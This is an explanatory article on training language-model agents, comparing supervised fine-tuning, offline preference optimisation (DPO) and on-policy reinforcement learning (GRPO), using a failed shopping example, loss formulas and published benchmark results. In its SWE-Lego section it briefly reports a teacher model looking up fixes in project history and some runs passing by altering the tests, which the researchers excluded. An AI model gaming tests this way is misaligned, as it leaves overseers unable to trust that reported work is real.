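# Training AI agents on failed attempts: offline preference optimisation compared with supervised fine-tuning and on-policy reinforcement learning

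## Agent trajectories and three ways to learn from them

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in an environment, such as a website, a set of software tools or a simulated house. The model writes an action, the environment returns a result, and the model chooses its next action based on that result. Developers have three main ways to make a general language model better at this. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate successful attempts. On-policy reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks during training and adjusts it according to how the attempts turn out. Offline preference optimisation uses a stored collection of good and bad attempts to train the model to favour the good over the bad. The methods differ most in what they do with failed attempts, which agents produce in large numbers.

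### The agent loop

A task begins with an instruction $u$. The agent picks an action $a_1$, the environment returns an observation $o_1$, the agent picks $a_2$ in view of everything so far, and the loop repeats until the task ends or the agent runs out of steps. In the notation of Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, the full record of one attempt is

$$e = (u, a_1, o_1, a_2, \dots, o_{n-1}, a_n).$$

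This record is a trajectory, and running the model in the environment to produce a new one is a rollout. At the end the trajectory receives a reward $r(u,e)$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the agent completed the task. The model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability, is the policy $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for the weights that training adjusts. The policy gives a whole trajectory the probability

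$$\pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \dots, o_{j-1}).$$

The product runs over the agent's actions only. Observations appear to the right of the bar because the agent reads them before acting, but the product doesn't include the probability that the environment returns them. The trajectory's full probability would include those factors, but they don't depend on $\theta$, so training can leave them out. In practice, Song and colleagues join the instruction, actions and observations into one long text and mask the observation tokens (words or pieces of words), so that only what the model wrote counts. This includes the short rationale their agents write before each action, since the formula treats rationale and action as one item.

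Because the chances of success at each turn multiply, an agent with a 90% chance of acting correctly at each turn has only about a 35% chance of completing ten turns without a mistake.

### A failed shopping trip

One example is a ten-turn shopping task modelled on the simulated online shop in *WebShop* (2022), by Yao, Chen and colleagues. The agent must buy black waterproof walking shoes with soft soles, in size 9, for less than 90 dollars. It searches, opens a product, finds it too expensive, goes back and searches again in different words. At turn five it opens a better candidate, and at turn six it selects size 8. It then selects black, opens the description to check that the shoes are waterproof, returns to the product page and, at turn ten, buys the shoes in the wrong size.

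WebShop's reward is the share of the requirements that the purchase meets, multiplied by a factor that drops when the product is the wrong kind. The example has five requirements (two attributes, two options and the price) and the shoes meet four, so the reward is 0.8. The attempt still counts as a failure because success requires a reward of 1.

The mistake is realistic. The largest gap between human experts and the trained agents of Yao and colleagues was in choosing options such as size and colour, where the experts scored 73.9 and an agent trained by imitation scored 45.2. Adding reinforcement learning raised that agent's average score from 59.9 to 62.4, but its option score fell to 38.9 and its success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. Those were small models, and later agents perform much better. Still, the result shows that when agents get partial credit, their average score can rise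 even if they don't fully meet any more requests.

Suppose the trainer counts only complete successes, so the run scores 0. The search, the price comparison and the description check were all sensible, but they receive the same score as the bad click at turn six, so the trainer can't tell from the score which step was wrong. A score that comes only at the end is a sparse, delayed reward, and working out which steps caused it is the problem of credit assignment.

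Imitation would discard the failed run and train the model to reproduce the actions of another run that ended with the right shoes. On-policy reinforcement learning would compare the failed run with the current model's other attempts at the same task and make its actions less likely if it scored below their average. It would then collect new attempts from the updated model. Preference training would pair the failed run with a successful one for the same instruction and make the successful run more likely relative to the failed one.

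GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) and DPO (direct preference optimisation) recur in this literature. GRPO compares attempts within a group, while DPO trains on preference pairs. Writers disagree about which methods count as reinforcement learning. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classifies DPO as reinforcement learning, alongside methods that maximise a reward directly. An agent described as trained without "online RL" may therefore still have learned from its failures.

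### Who produced the data, and when

This debate often mixes up whether training is on-policy with whether it is online. Training is on-policy when the current policy produced the trajectories, and off-policy when they came from another source, such as a human expert, another model or an older version of the policy. It is online when new trajectories arrive during training, and offline otherwise. All four combinations are possible. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two distinctions in this way.

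| | Fixed dataset (offline) | New trajectories during training (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy produced them (on-policy) | The model's own attempts, collected just before training | GRPO, with new attempts after each update |
| Somebody else produced them (off-policy) | Stored expert runs | A stronger model that keeps supplying new runs |

The top left cell needs a qualification. Stored attempts are strictly on-policy only until the first update, which changes the model that produced them. They become increasingly off-policy as training proceeds.

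An agent's actions determine what it sees next, so it matters who produced the training data. An expert shopper who always picks the right size never reaches a page with size 8 selected by mistake. The expert's runs therefore contain no example of noticing and fixing this error, which the agent does make. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent gets itself into is called distribution shift. Zhao and colleagues point out that training on trajectories the learner didn't produce may fail to correct errors that arise only in the learner's own. However, such off-policy data can also show the model useful behaviour that it would hardly ever produce by itself.

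Preference training is usually offline, but the loss function, the formula that training minimises, does not require it to be. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO does not depend on how its samples were generated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an online version in which the current policy writes several responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The best and worst responses become a pair, and the procedure repeats after every update.

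Offline training can also use an agent's own failed attempts. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to research questions on the web. They first fine-tuned it on successful trajectories from stronger proprietary models. Then they had the fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, used a strong language model to score the attempts, and paired each of the two best with each of the two worst, giving up to four pairs per task. They kept a pair only if its preferred attempt scored strictly higher. About 21,000 pairs remained, and DPO on this fixed set completed the training. The procedure is offline because the agent made all its attempts on the web before DPO began. It is also close to on-policy, since both attempts in every pair came from the model that DPO then trained.

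Other designs are only partly on-policy. Song and colleagues pair the model's failures with expert successes, so only the failed half of each pair is close to on-policy. They also collect new failures from the improved agent before a second round of training on WebShop, which puts their method between offline and online. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) takes a situation from an expert's trajectory, samples a single action from the model being trained rather than a complete attempt, and contrasts that action with the expert's. In the shopping example, the expert's run would supply the product page at turn six, and the model's click on size 8 would be the rejected action, paired with the expert's click on size 9.

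### Staying close to a reference policy

Stored attempts stay relevant only while the model still behaves roughly like the one that produced them. The usual way to keep it from wandering off is a penalty on the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the policy in training and a reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model taken after supervised fine-tuning. To compute it, run the new policy and ask of each trajectory how many times more probable it is under the new policy than under the reference. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

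$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(e \mid u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e \mid u)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours behaviour to which the reference assigns low probability. Training then maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

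If the reference policy at turn six picks size 9 with probability 0.6 and size 8 with probability 0.4, a new policy that picks size 9 with probability 0.9 has a divergence of about 0.23 at that step, and one that picks it with probability 0.99 has a divergence of about 0.46. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value that Song and colleagues used in their preference loss, the penalties are roughly 0.02 and 0.05. If success depends only on choosing the right size, the expected reward rises by 0.3 or more, which far outweighs the penalty. The purpose of the penalty is to discourage changes that bring no reward, which protects general abilities that the reward does not measure. DPO is derived from the same trade-off and includes the reference policy in its loss.

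### The test environments

Most of the evidence on agent training discussed here comes from eight environments. They differ in whether they give partial credit and whether a trainer can rerun them cheaply or must pay for live web searches.

- WebShop contains 1.18 million real products and 12,087 shopping instructions, and gives partial credit.
- ScienceWorld, which Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built, is a text simulation of 30 elementary-school science tasks, such as testing whether a fork conducts electricity, with partial credit for subgoals.
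- ALFWorld, from Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), sets six types of household chore in text, with separate tests in rooms that the agent has and has not met in training; the reward in its text version is all or nothing.
- GAIA, from Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), has 466 questions that call for browsing, reading files and using tools, each with one short answer.
- BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check, as *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes it; *QREF* (2026) also uses its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, with 289 questions.
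- XBench-DeepSearch has 100 questions in its Chinese version, which require several rounds of search and which experts keep refreshing, according to *ReThinker* (2026).
- tau-bench, from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), puts the agent in customer service, where it must help a simulated customer while obeying company rules; the reward is 0 or 1 and depends on the final state of the database and on whether the customer received the necessary information.
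- StableToolBench, from Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), tests the use of software tools on 765 tasks, with GPT-4 as judge, and falls back on stored and simulated replies because many of the live services in its predecessor had stopped working.

Scores on these tests quickly become outdated. In 2023, GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% of GAIA's questions, while people answered 92%. By February 2026, the agent in *ReThinker*, running on Gemini 3 Pro, reached 82% on GAIA and 90% on XBench-DeepSearch. *J-tau* (2026) reports that tau-bench, which has added a telecom section to its original retail and airline ones, still contains some tasks that no agent can solve, even after revisions. Small differences between two training methods on a single test therefore deserve some caution.

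### How much can stored attempts replace?

On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on its own mistakes alongside its own better attempts, which imitation of experts does not. A stored set of preference pairs can provide both, but it cannot include mistakes that the model starts making only after training has changed it, or solutions that it would have found by exploring further. For example, a shopping agent that has learned to pick the right size may start buying from the wrong page of results, a mistake that is missing from pairs collected earlier.

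*Agentic-DPO* claims only that offline training recovers part of what reinforcement learning teaches a model about its own errors. Zhou and colleagues go further, arguing that agents that do research on the web don't need expensive online reinforcement learning to get strong results. They disagree about how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning a trainer can get from stored successes and failures. That depends on whether the benefit comes mostly from the contrast between good and bad attempts, which a dataset can preserve, or from the steady supply of new attempts.

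## The case for imitating successful trajectories

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses a successful trajectory as a worked example. At each step, the model receives the instruction and everything that has happened so far, and training raises the probability it gives to what the successful agent wrote next. Engineers have trained self-driving vehicles this way since the 1980s, calling it behaviour cloning, and most of the theory about its strengths and weaknesses comes from that older work.

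### The loss and its mask

Join the instruction, actions and observations into one text of $N$ tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Let $m_k$ be 1 if the agent wrote token $k$, and 0 if the token came from the instruction or the environment. The loss for one trajectory is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} m_k \log \pi_\theta(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}).$$

The zeros remove observations from the sum, though the model still reads them as context. Without this mask, much of the training would teach the model to predict the text of web pages, which the environment supplies. The remaining terms add up to $-\log \pi_\theta(e \mid u)$, so lowering the loss makes the successful run as a whole more probable.

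Suppose an expert shopper selects size 9 and the model gives that choice a probability of 0.6. The choice adds 0.51 to the loss, but only 0.05 once training raises the probability to 0.95. Every token the agent wrote contributes a term like this, so a run of ten turns with 50 tokens each provides 500 targets, whereas a final score provides one number.

The training targets are also fixed, so a bad update can't spoil the data for the next one, as it can when the model generates its own data. Training needs no environment, reward or second model. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that imitation removes the need for exploration and is often much more stable than reinforcement learning.

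The loss does not compare the alternatives with one another. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the gradient of the loss as that of reinforcement learning with an unusual reward, which is $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ if the model's output $y$ matches the demonstration and zero otherwise. Selecting size 8 and abandoning the purchase both receive zero reward, as would a sensible detour that the expert did not take.

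### How far good data can go

People who favour imitation often argue that weak data has held it back, not the method. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on software repair. They wanted to avoid reinforcement learning because it needs more computation and heavier infrastructure, and training can collapse when its settings are slightly off.

Tao and colleagues assembled 32,119 tasks from more than 3,000 Python projects, each with tests that the agent could run. Real code changes supplied 18,409 of the tasks, and bugs that they injected automatically supplied the other 13,710. Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters, then attempted the tasks, with up to 100 turns for each. The model sometimes looked up the fix in the project's version history, so they hid the history. They also repaired a common formatting mistake in its tool calls and threw out runs that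 passed by altering the tests. They then trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on the 14,110 fully successful runs that remained and about 4,000 partial successes.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real issues from software projects, the 8B model went from 7.6% to 42.2% and the 32B model from 23.2% to 52.6%. The new data accounted for 25.6 points of the larger model's gain, and refinements to the training procedure for the other 3.8. Tao and colleagues compare it with other 32B models:

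| Model | Training | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Dev-32B | Reinforcement learning | 36.6% |
| DeepSWE-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning | 42.2% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | SFT | 52.6% |
| CWM-32B | Further pre-training, SFT and reinforcement learning | 53.9% |

The other models' scores may include some answers found in the version history. With access to that history, the SWE-Lego model scores 57.6%. But the models in the table also differ in their starting points, data and surrounding software, and Tao and colleagues didn't train their own model with reinforcement learning for comparison. Their result is good evidence that imitation can pass on much of a strong agent's skill with little compute. It is weaker evidence about what to do when no stronger agent exists, since their teacher was fifteen times the size of the larger student.

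The project also used failed runs. The partial successes were runs in which the teacher found the right file but didn't fix the bug, and adding them raised the 8B model's score from 41.0% to 42.2%. Tao and colleagues also trained a separate verifier on 5,000 successful and 13,000 failed runs to predict whether an attempt had worked. Using it to pick the best of 16 attempts raised the 32B model's score to 58.8%.

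### How errors compound

An agent that errs on 2% of its turns completes $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, of 20-turn tasks without a mistake. If it recovers from nine in ten of its mistakes, about 96% of runs can succeed, compared with 67% if it never recovers.

Because of distribution shift, imitation gives little reason to expect recovery: the 2% describes only situations that the expert visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ on each turn as long as it stays on the expert's path, and that after its first slip it does everything wrong. A first slip at turn $t$ then spoils all $T - t + 1$ turns that remain, so the expected number of wrong turns is at most

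$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

When one slip leads to more, the estimated number of wrong turns grows with the square of the task's length. With a 2% error rate, a 20-turn task would have 4.2 wrong turns, compared with 0.4 if slips did not affect later turns. For a 40-turn task, the estimates are 16.4 and 0.8.

The result is correct, but Foster and colleagues point out that the square comes from giving every turn its own reward. If a run earns a single score of 0 or 1, a ruined run loses at most one point however many turns went wrong, so the same argument gives a loss that grows only in proportion to $T$.

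They also improve on that bound for the logarithmic loss that language models use. Because this loss measures the probability of entire trajectories, it controls how often the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run, and not just the average error per turn. In a version that Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give for text generation, the learner's expected score falls short of the expert's by at most

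$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of expert trajectories and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the model could represent. The length of the task doesn't appear. In the experiments of Foster and colleagues with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall likewise did not grow with the length of the run. Their tests on language generation mostly agreed, though less cleanly.

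All of this assumes that the model can represent the expert's policy. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when it can't, the error of next-token training can grow with length again, even if the model can represent a policy close to the expert's. Every loss that adds up errors token by token has this problem to some degree. One of their examples of such a mismatch is a weaker student imitating a powerful teacher, which is the usual arrangement for training small agents and may well describe an 8B model imitating a 480B one. Tao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between the number of turns in a run and the success rate. That fits with compounding errors, but harder tasks also take more turns, so the correlation can't show that compounding errors are the cause.

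More direct evidence comes from experiments that put failures into an agent's context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and found that seeing a tool call fail made them more likely to repeat it. Among a fixed set of candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, inserted either failed turns or neutral text of the same length, while holding the state of the environment and the remaining number of actions fixed. The failed turns lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than the neutral text did. So a mistake can do harm just by staying in the agent's context, although the harm in that experiment was modest. This figure excludes the further harm from mistakes that also change the environment, such as buying the wrong shoes.

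### Training on the model's own successes

One response is to let the model practise. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), the model attempts each training task several times, a checker keeps the attempts that succeeded, and the trainer applies the SFT loss to those. The data now contain situations that the model itself gets into, including some slips from which it recovered. (DAgger and on-policy distillation get there differently, by having an expert or teacher supply guidance in the situations that the learner reaches.)

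Kruengkrai and Yoshino (2025), in *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*, trained an agent on successful trajectories in ALFWorld's simulated households. They first trained GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, on 42 expert demonstrations, after which it completed 48% of tasks in familiar rooms and 35% in new ones. It then went through ten rounds of 400 attempts, training on its successes, which raised the figures to 76% and 68%. The first stage took about five minutes on one graphics processor and the second about two hours.

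They also show why this form of practice learns nothing from failure. A simple reinforcement-learning objective weights the log-probability of each action by its return $g_t$, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \,\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid u, a_1, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}).$$

If the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful run, then $g_t = 1$ for every action in a success and $g_t = 0$ for every action in a failure. The objective is then the SFT loss on the successes with its sign reversed, and failures contribute nothing. A task the model never solves therefore adds nothing to training, however many attempts the model makes, and the training set over-represents tasks that were already easy.

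Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *NAT* that trainers typically discard over 80% of the data they collect because the attempts failed. Their own first round did better, with GPT-3.5 answering between 41% and 68% of the questions in their three datasets, but returns diminished quickly in later rounds. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, second and third attempts solved only another 8% and 4% of the questions. Wang, Han and colleagues estimate that the share solved would probably stay below 60% even with an unlimited budget. In SWE-Lego, about 70% of the teacher's attempts failed to qualify.

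### Labelling failures in the prompt

A trainer can keep the failed runs and still use the SFT loss by telling the model which runs succeeded and which failed. In *Learning From Failure*, the earlier version of the *NAT* paper, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) added a sentence to each training prompt asking for a correct or an incorrect solution, depending on how the run had ended. After training, they always asked for a correct one. The idea is that the model can learn useful reasoning from both kinds of run while associating the mistakes with the request for an incorrect solution.

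One study trained a 7B Llama 2 model on runs by GPT-3.5 on arithmetic problems, of which 2,000 were successful and 10,000 had failed. Training on the successes alone gave an average accuracy of 55.9% on four tests. Adding the failures without labelling them as failures raised this to 63.4%, and adding them with the label raised it to 64.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra runs and only a little from the label. With a 13B model and 5,000 successes, adding unlabelled failures lowered the average from 70.8% to 69.1%, while adding labelled ones instead raised it by only half a point.

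The results depended heavily on which model produced the failures. When 10,000 failed runs came from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model instead of GPT-3.5, accuracy with 2,000 successes fell to 52.7%, below training on successes alone. This suggests that the student was mainly copying good reasoning from a stronger model whose final answers happened to be wrong. At the same time, the share of its tool calls that were faulty rose from 3.6% to 7.9% on one of the tests. An agent that must learn from its own failures has no stronger model to copy, so these results give little reason to expect that it would benefit.

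Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training with labelled failures outperformed DPO and PPO, an older on-policy method, in a setting with few attempts to learn from. Adding failures to 500 successes also made the model better at predicting held-out successful runs, but its performance levelled off well below that of a model trained on 2,500 successes.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Xueyun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that negative examples improve generalisation outside the training domain, though its examples are reasoning samples rather than agent runs. In *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026), however, a 7B Qwen model completed 17.8% of unseen tasks in WebArena, a test of web navigation, after training on successes, but only 14.5% after training on failures, even though these were labelled as failures.

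### Leaving out the bad steps

Successful runs contain mistakes too, and plain SFT copies them. In one example from Kruengkrai and Yoshino, the agent tries to close a side table, the environment returns "Nothing happens", and the agent later completes its task. They set the return $g_t$ to zero for any action that produces such a message. The failed action stays in the context, so the model still learns what to do after it, but training no longer makes the action itself more likely. This raised success in ALFWorld from 76% to 82% in familiar rooms and from 68% to 76% in new ones. Deleting the failed actions altogether raised it only to 79% and 74%. Tao and colleagues use nearly the same method in SWE-Lego, searching the terminal output for error messages, and attribute a gain of about two points to it for both of their models.

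Kruengkrai and Yoshino then also used runs that had failed outright. They paired each failed run with a successful one that had the same goal, and spliced actions found only in the failed run into the successful one, each followed by an invented "Nothing happens" response. Training on the spliced runs raised the scores to 87% and 78%. The gain was larger on goals that people had phrased in their own words, from 44% to 55% in new rooms. Mixing in the failed runs unaltered gave only 70% in new rooms, so the splicing mattered. In ScienceWorld, where successful runs contain fewer failed actions, the whole procedure added only about two points to ordinary practice.

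The method only catches errors that the environment reports. A shop returns no error when the agent clicks on size 8, so this mistake would keep its full weight in any run that the trainer had marked as a success. Even when the method catches an error, a weight of zero only stops training from raising the action's probability and doesn't lower it.

### Giving a failed run a new goal

The run that bought size 8 shoes failed only because the customer wanted size 9, and it would be a correct demonstration for a customer who wanted size 8. Hindsight experience replay, a robotics method from 2017, makes use of such failures by replacing the intended goal with the one the robot reached. Kruengkrai and Yoshino judged it hard to apply to open-ended text tasks, where somebody has to work out what a run achieved and describe it. Ding uses language models to do this.

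The procedure first discards runs with serious flaws, such as invented observations. A model lists what each remaining run achieved and then writes a natural request that the run would satisfy. A second model from a different developer must agree that the run fulfils the new request. Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs from GPT-3.5 on 612 WebArena tasks, and the procedure accepted 2,144 of the failures. The relabelling cost $2.98, and human raters judged 97% of a sample of the accepted runs to be valid.

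On 200 unseen tasks, the 7B Qwen model scored 17.8% when trained on successes alone and 24.0% when relabelled failures were added as ordinary SFT examples. The choice of goal matters, because random goals gave only 20.4% even in the full procedure. Runs that ended incomplete or broke one of the customer's constraints helped most, while runs that crashed on a tool error helped little because they had achieved almost nothing to relabel.

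Failed runs can also be used to generate new training examples. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), a teacher model takes a failed run and the reason it failed, then writes examples of the missing procedure. It is instructed not to reveal the answer to the original task.

Ding's full procedure adds DPO to imitation, marking the same run as preferred under its new goal and rejected under its original one. This raised the 7B model's score from 24.0% to 26.5%, and two further rounds with the model's own new failures raised it to 28.2%. SFT on the relabelled shoe purchase teaches the model to buy size 8 for a customer who asks for it, and DPO also teaches it that the same purchase is wrong for a customer who asks for size 9.

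## The case for on-policy reinforcement learning

Ding's agent kept improving over two extra rounds of training on its own new failures. On-policy reinforcement learning collects new attempts much more often, after every update or every few updates.

### From the policy gradient to GRPO

The goal is to raise the expected reward, meaning the average score over all the attempts that the current policy might make. A web shop has no formula for how that score would change with the model's weights, so the trainer can't calculate the improvement directly. The policy gradient gets around this by sampling. The model makes an attempt, and the trainer shifts the weights to make the actions in that attempt more probable if it scored well and less probable if it scored badly:

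$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\big(r(u,e) - b\big)\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \dots, o_{j-1})\right].$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, and each term in the sum is the change of weights that would make one action more probable. The trainer subtracts a baseline $b$ from the score. With $b = 0$, failures that score 0 contribute nothing, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. If $b$ is the average score, failures get a negative weight. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia et al., 2025) proves that a baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average gradient unchanged. The baseline is meant to make individual estimates less noisy.

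GRPO takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose the task is to buy the size 9 shoes.

1. The current policy makes eight attempts, of which two succeed. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s.
2. The trainer subtracts the group's average, 0.25, which leaves 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure.
3. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, 0.43, gives 1.73 and −0.58. This number is the attempt's advantage $\hat{A}$, and every token that the model wrote in the attempt receives it.
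4. The trainer updates the weights to increase $\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$, averaged over all those tokens, and the policy then makes new attempts.

In the last step, $\rho$ is the token's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the policy that made the attempt. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a common setting, a successful attempt stops pushing up the probability of a token that started at 0.40 once it reaches 0.48, and a failed attempt stops pushing it down once it reaches 0.32. This limit is useful because trainers often make several updates from one batch of attempts, which become less representative of the model with each update. Many versions also subtract the KL penalty.

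### Practice in the agent's own situations

An agent that tends to select size 8 by mistake will do so in its own training attempts. In one of them, it may notice the mistake and switch to size 9 before buying, a correction that no expert run shows. That attempt scores above the group's average, so training reinforces the correction in the situation where it is needed. The training data also changes as the agent's typical mistakes change. Training on the agent's own attempts therefore removes the distribution shift of imitation, at least for the kinds of task that the trainer supplies.

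*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how reusing attempts affects learning. A small model was trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with each batch of attempts used for one, five or ten updates. The agent learned faster and did better on related puzzles when every update used new attempts. Training on a fixed dataset is an extreme case of reuse, though the experiment used reinforcement-learning losses rather than a preference loss.

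Some of the benefit comes from training on new attempts, even without any penalty for failures. *WebGym* (2026) describes an 8B model that learned to operate websites from screenshots. Its training raised the probability of successful attempts and discarded the rest, which amounts to rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a constant supply of new data. The model's success rate on test tasks rose from 26.2% to 42.9%.

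The agent can also discover strategies that no demonstration contains, because anything it might do will eventually appear in an attempt, and training reinforces whatever works. A common objection is that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. If so, success on a single try should rise while the chance of at least one success in three tries barely changes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSailor-V2*, found this pattern on GAIA and XBench-DeepSearch, but both measures rose on the harder BrowseComp questions. They conclude that training expanded what the model could solve.

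Three attempts are too few to show whether a strategy is new or was only rare before training. A strategy that the model used once in 50 attempts before training would appear in only about 6% of sets of three, so if it became common, it would usually look new. For a stored dataset, though, a rare strategy is nearly the same as a new one, because a few stored attempts per task would usually miss it too.

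### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. For independent attempts with a reward of 0 or 1, the chances are as follows.

| Success rate on the task | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Group has both outcomes |
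|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | under 0.1% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | under 0.1% | 34% |
| 20% | 17% | under 0.1% | 83% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 95% | under 0.1% | 66% | 34% |

Larger groups help, but slowly. With 16 attempts at a task that has a 5% success rate, all of them still fail 44% of the time, and the trainer has to run twice as many rollouts as with a group of 8.

Partial credit is another way to create differences. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8B model on software tasks with GRPO. The model scored 4% before training, 4.2% when rewarded only for passing the full test suite, and 22% when rewarded for the share of tests passed. Part of the gap between the two rewards may reflect the scoring, since they describe the score on these tasks as a share of tests passed too. They also had only 25 evaluation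 tasks. Still, the result for the all-or-nothing reward is what we would expect from the table for a model that rarely succeeds.

### Starting from demonstrations

The usual remedy is to fine-tune on demonstrations first. If this raises the success rate from 5% to 50%, the share of useful groups rises from a third to nearly all. Li and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning a critical prerequisite because without it their agent would rarely complete a task and so rarely receive a reward. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also stresses the importance of an imitation stage for web agents that learn from pass-or-fail rewards. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes a 4B model trained first on a small set of a stronger model's runs and then with GRPO in live browsers.

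It is less clear how to divide a budget between the two stages. Wang and Ammanabrolu studied this with a 1.5B Qwen model in TextWorld, a text adventure game, using PPO for the second stage. They assumed that a demonstration costs as much as ten reinforcement-learning attempts and compared six ways of splitting the same total budget. They trained the model on quests with two rooms and four steps, and also tested it on harder quests with four rooms and eight steps.

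| Demonstrations | Attempts | Training-level quests: SFT only | After PPO | Harder quests: SFT only | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 54% | – | 11% |
| 20 | 800 | 59% | 62% | 15% | 15% |
| 40 | 600 | 75% | 72% | 51% | 44% |
| 60 | 400 | 71% | 85% | 53% | 59% |
| 80 | 200 | 94% | 95% | 29% | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 95% | – | 55% | – |

Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend 60 demonstrations and 400 attempts, and conclude that reinforcement learning is essential for generalising to harder tasks. Their results support this only weakly. Compared with using the whole budget for demonstrations, the recommended mixture scores four points higher on the harder quests but ten points lower on the easier ones. The four-point gain is also small compared with the variation in the SFT-only results, which fall from 53% to 29% and then rise to 55% as demonstrations increase. *How to Train Your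 LLM Web Agent*, a study of 240 configurations of imitation followed by GRPO, notes that results in this field often depend on random seeds and decoding settings.

In a longer run without demonstrations, however, the model completed 88% of the training-level quests after 5,000 attempts but only 12% of the harder ones. Training on 60 demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning, gave 53% on the harder quests. In this experiment, the ability to generalise came mostly from the demonstrations. Given enough attempts, though, reinforcement learning can reach a high success rate on the tasks the model practises, even without demonstrations.

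The demonstrations have to fit the task. When Wang and Ammanabrolu fine-tuned the model on ALFWorld's household chores and then trained it with reinforcement learning in TextWorld, or did the reverse, the policy quickly collapsed.

A trainer can also adjust the difficulty of tasks so that more of them produce a mix of successful and failed attempts. *WebRL* introduced a curriculum that does this for web agents. It generates new tasks from the agent's failed attempts during training, so a failure helps to choose later tasks even when its score provides no training signal. Featherless AI's *WebRL-Llama-3.1-8B Overview* gives the resulting 8B model's average success rate on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks, as 42.4%, well above that of the general-purpose Llama model of the same size.

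### One score for many turns

Even when a group contains both successes and failures, GRPO penalises the sensible search in the failed shoe purchase as much as the click on size 8. But He and colleagues prove that a single score for the whole response gives the right gradient on average, even if the true rewards belong to individual tokens. Sensible searches also occur in successful attempts, where they get positive advantages, so the undeserved penalties cancel out over enough attempts.

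But that takes many attempts. Suppose an agent makes a certain choice half of the time, and the choice raises its chance of success from 45% to 55%. We can estimate this ten-point effect from $N$ attempts by comparing those with the choice to those without it, and the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. With eight attempts the standard error is 35 points, and reducing it to five points takes about 400. Long tasks contain many such choices, and each adds noise to the estimated effects of the others.

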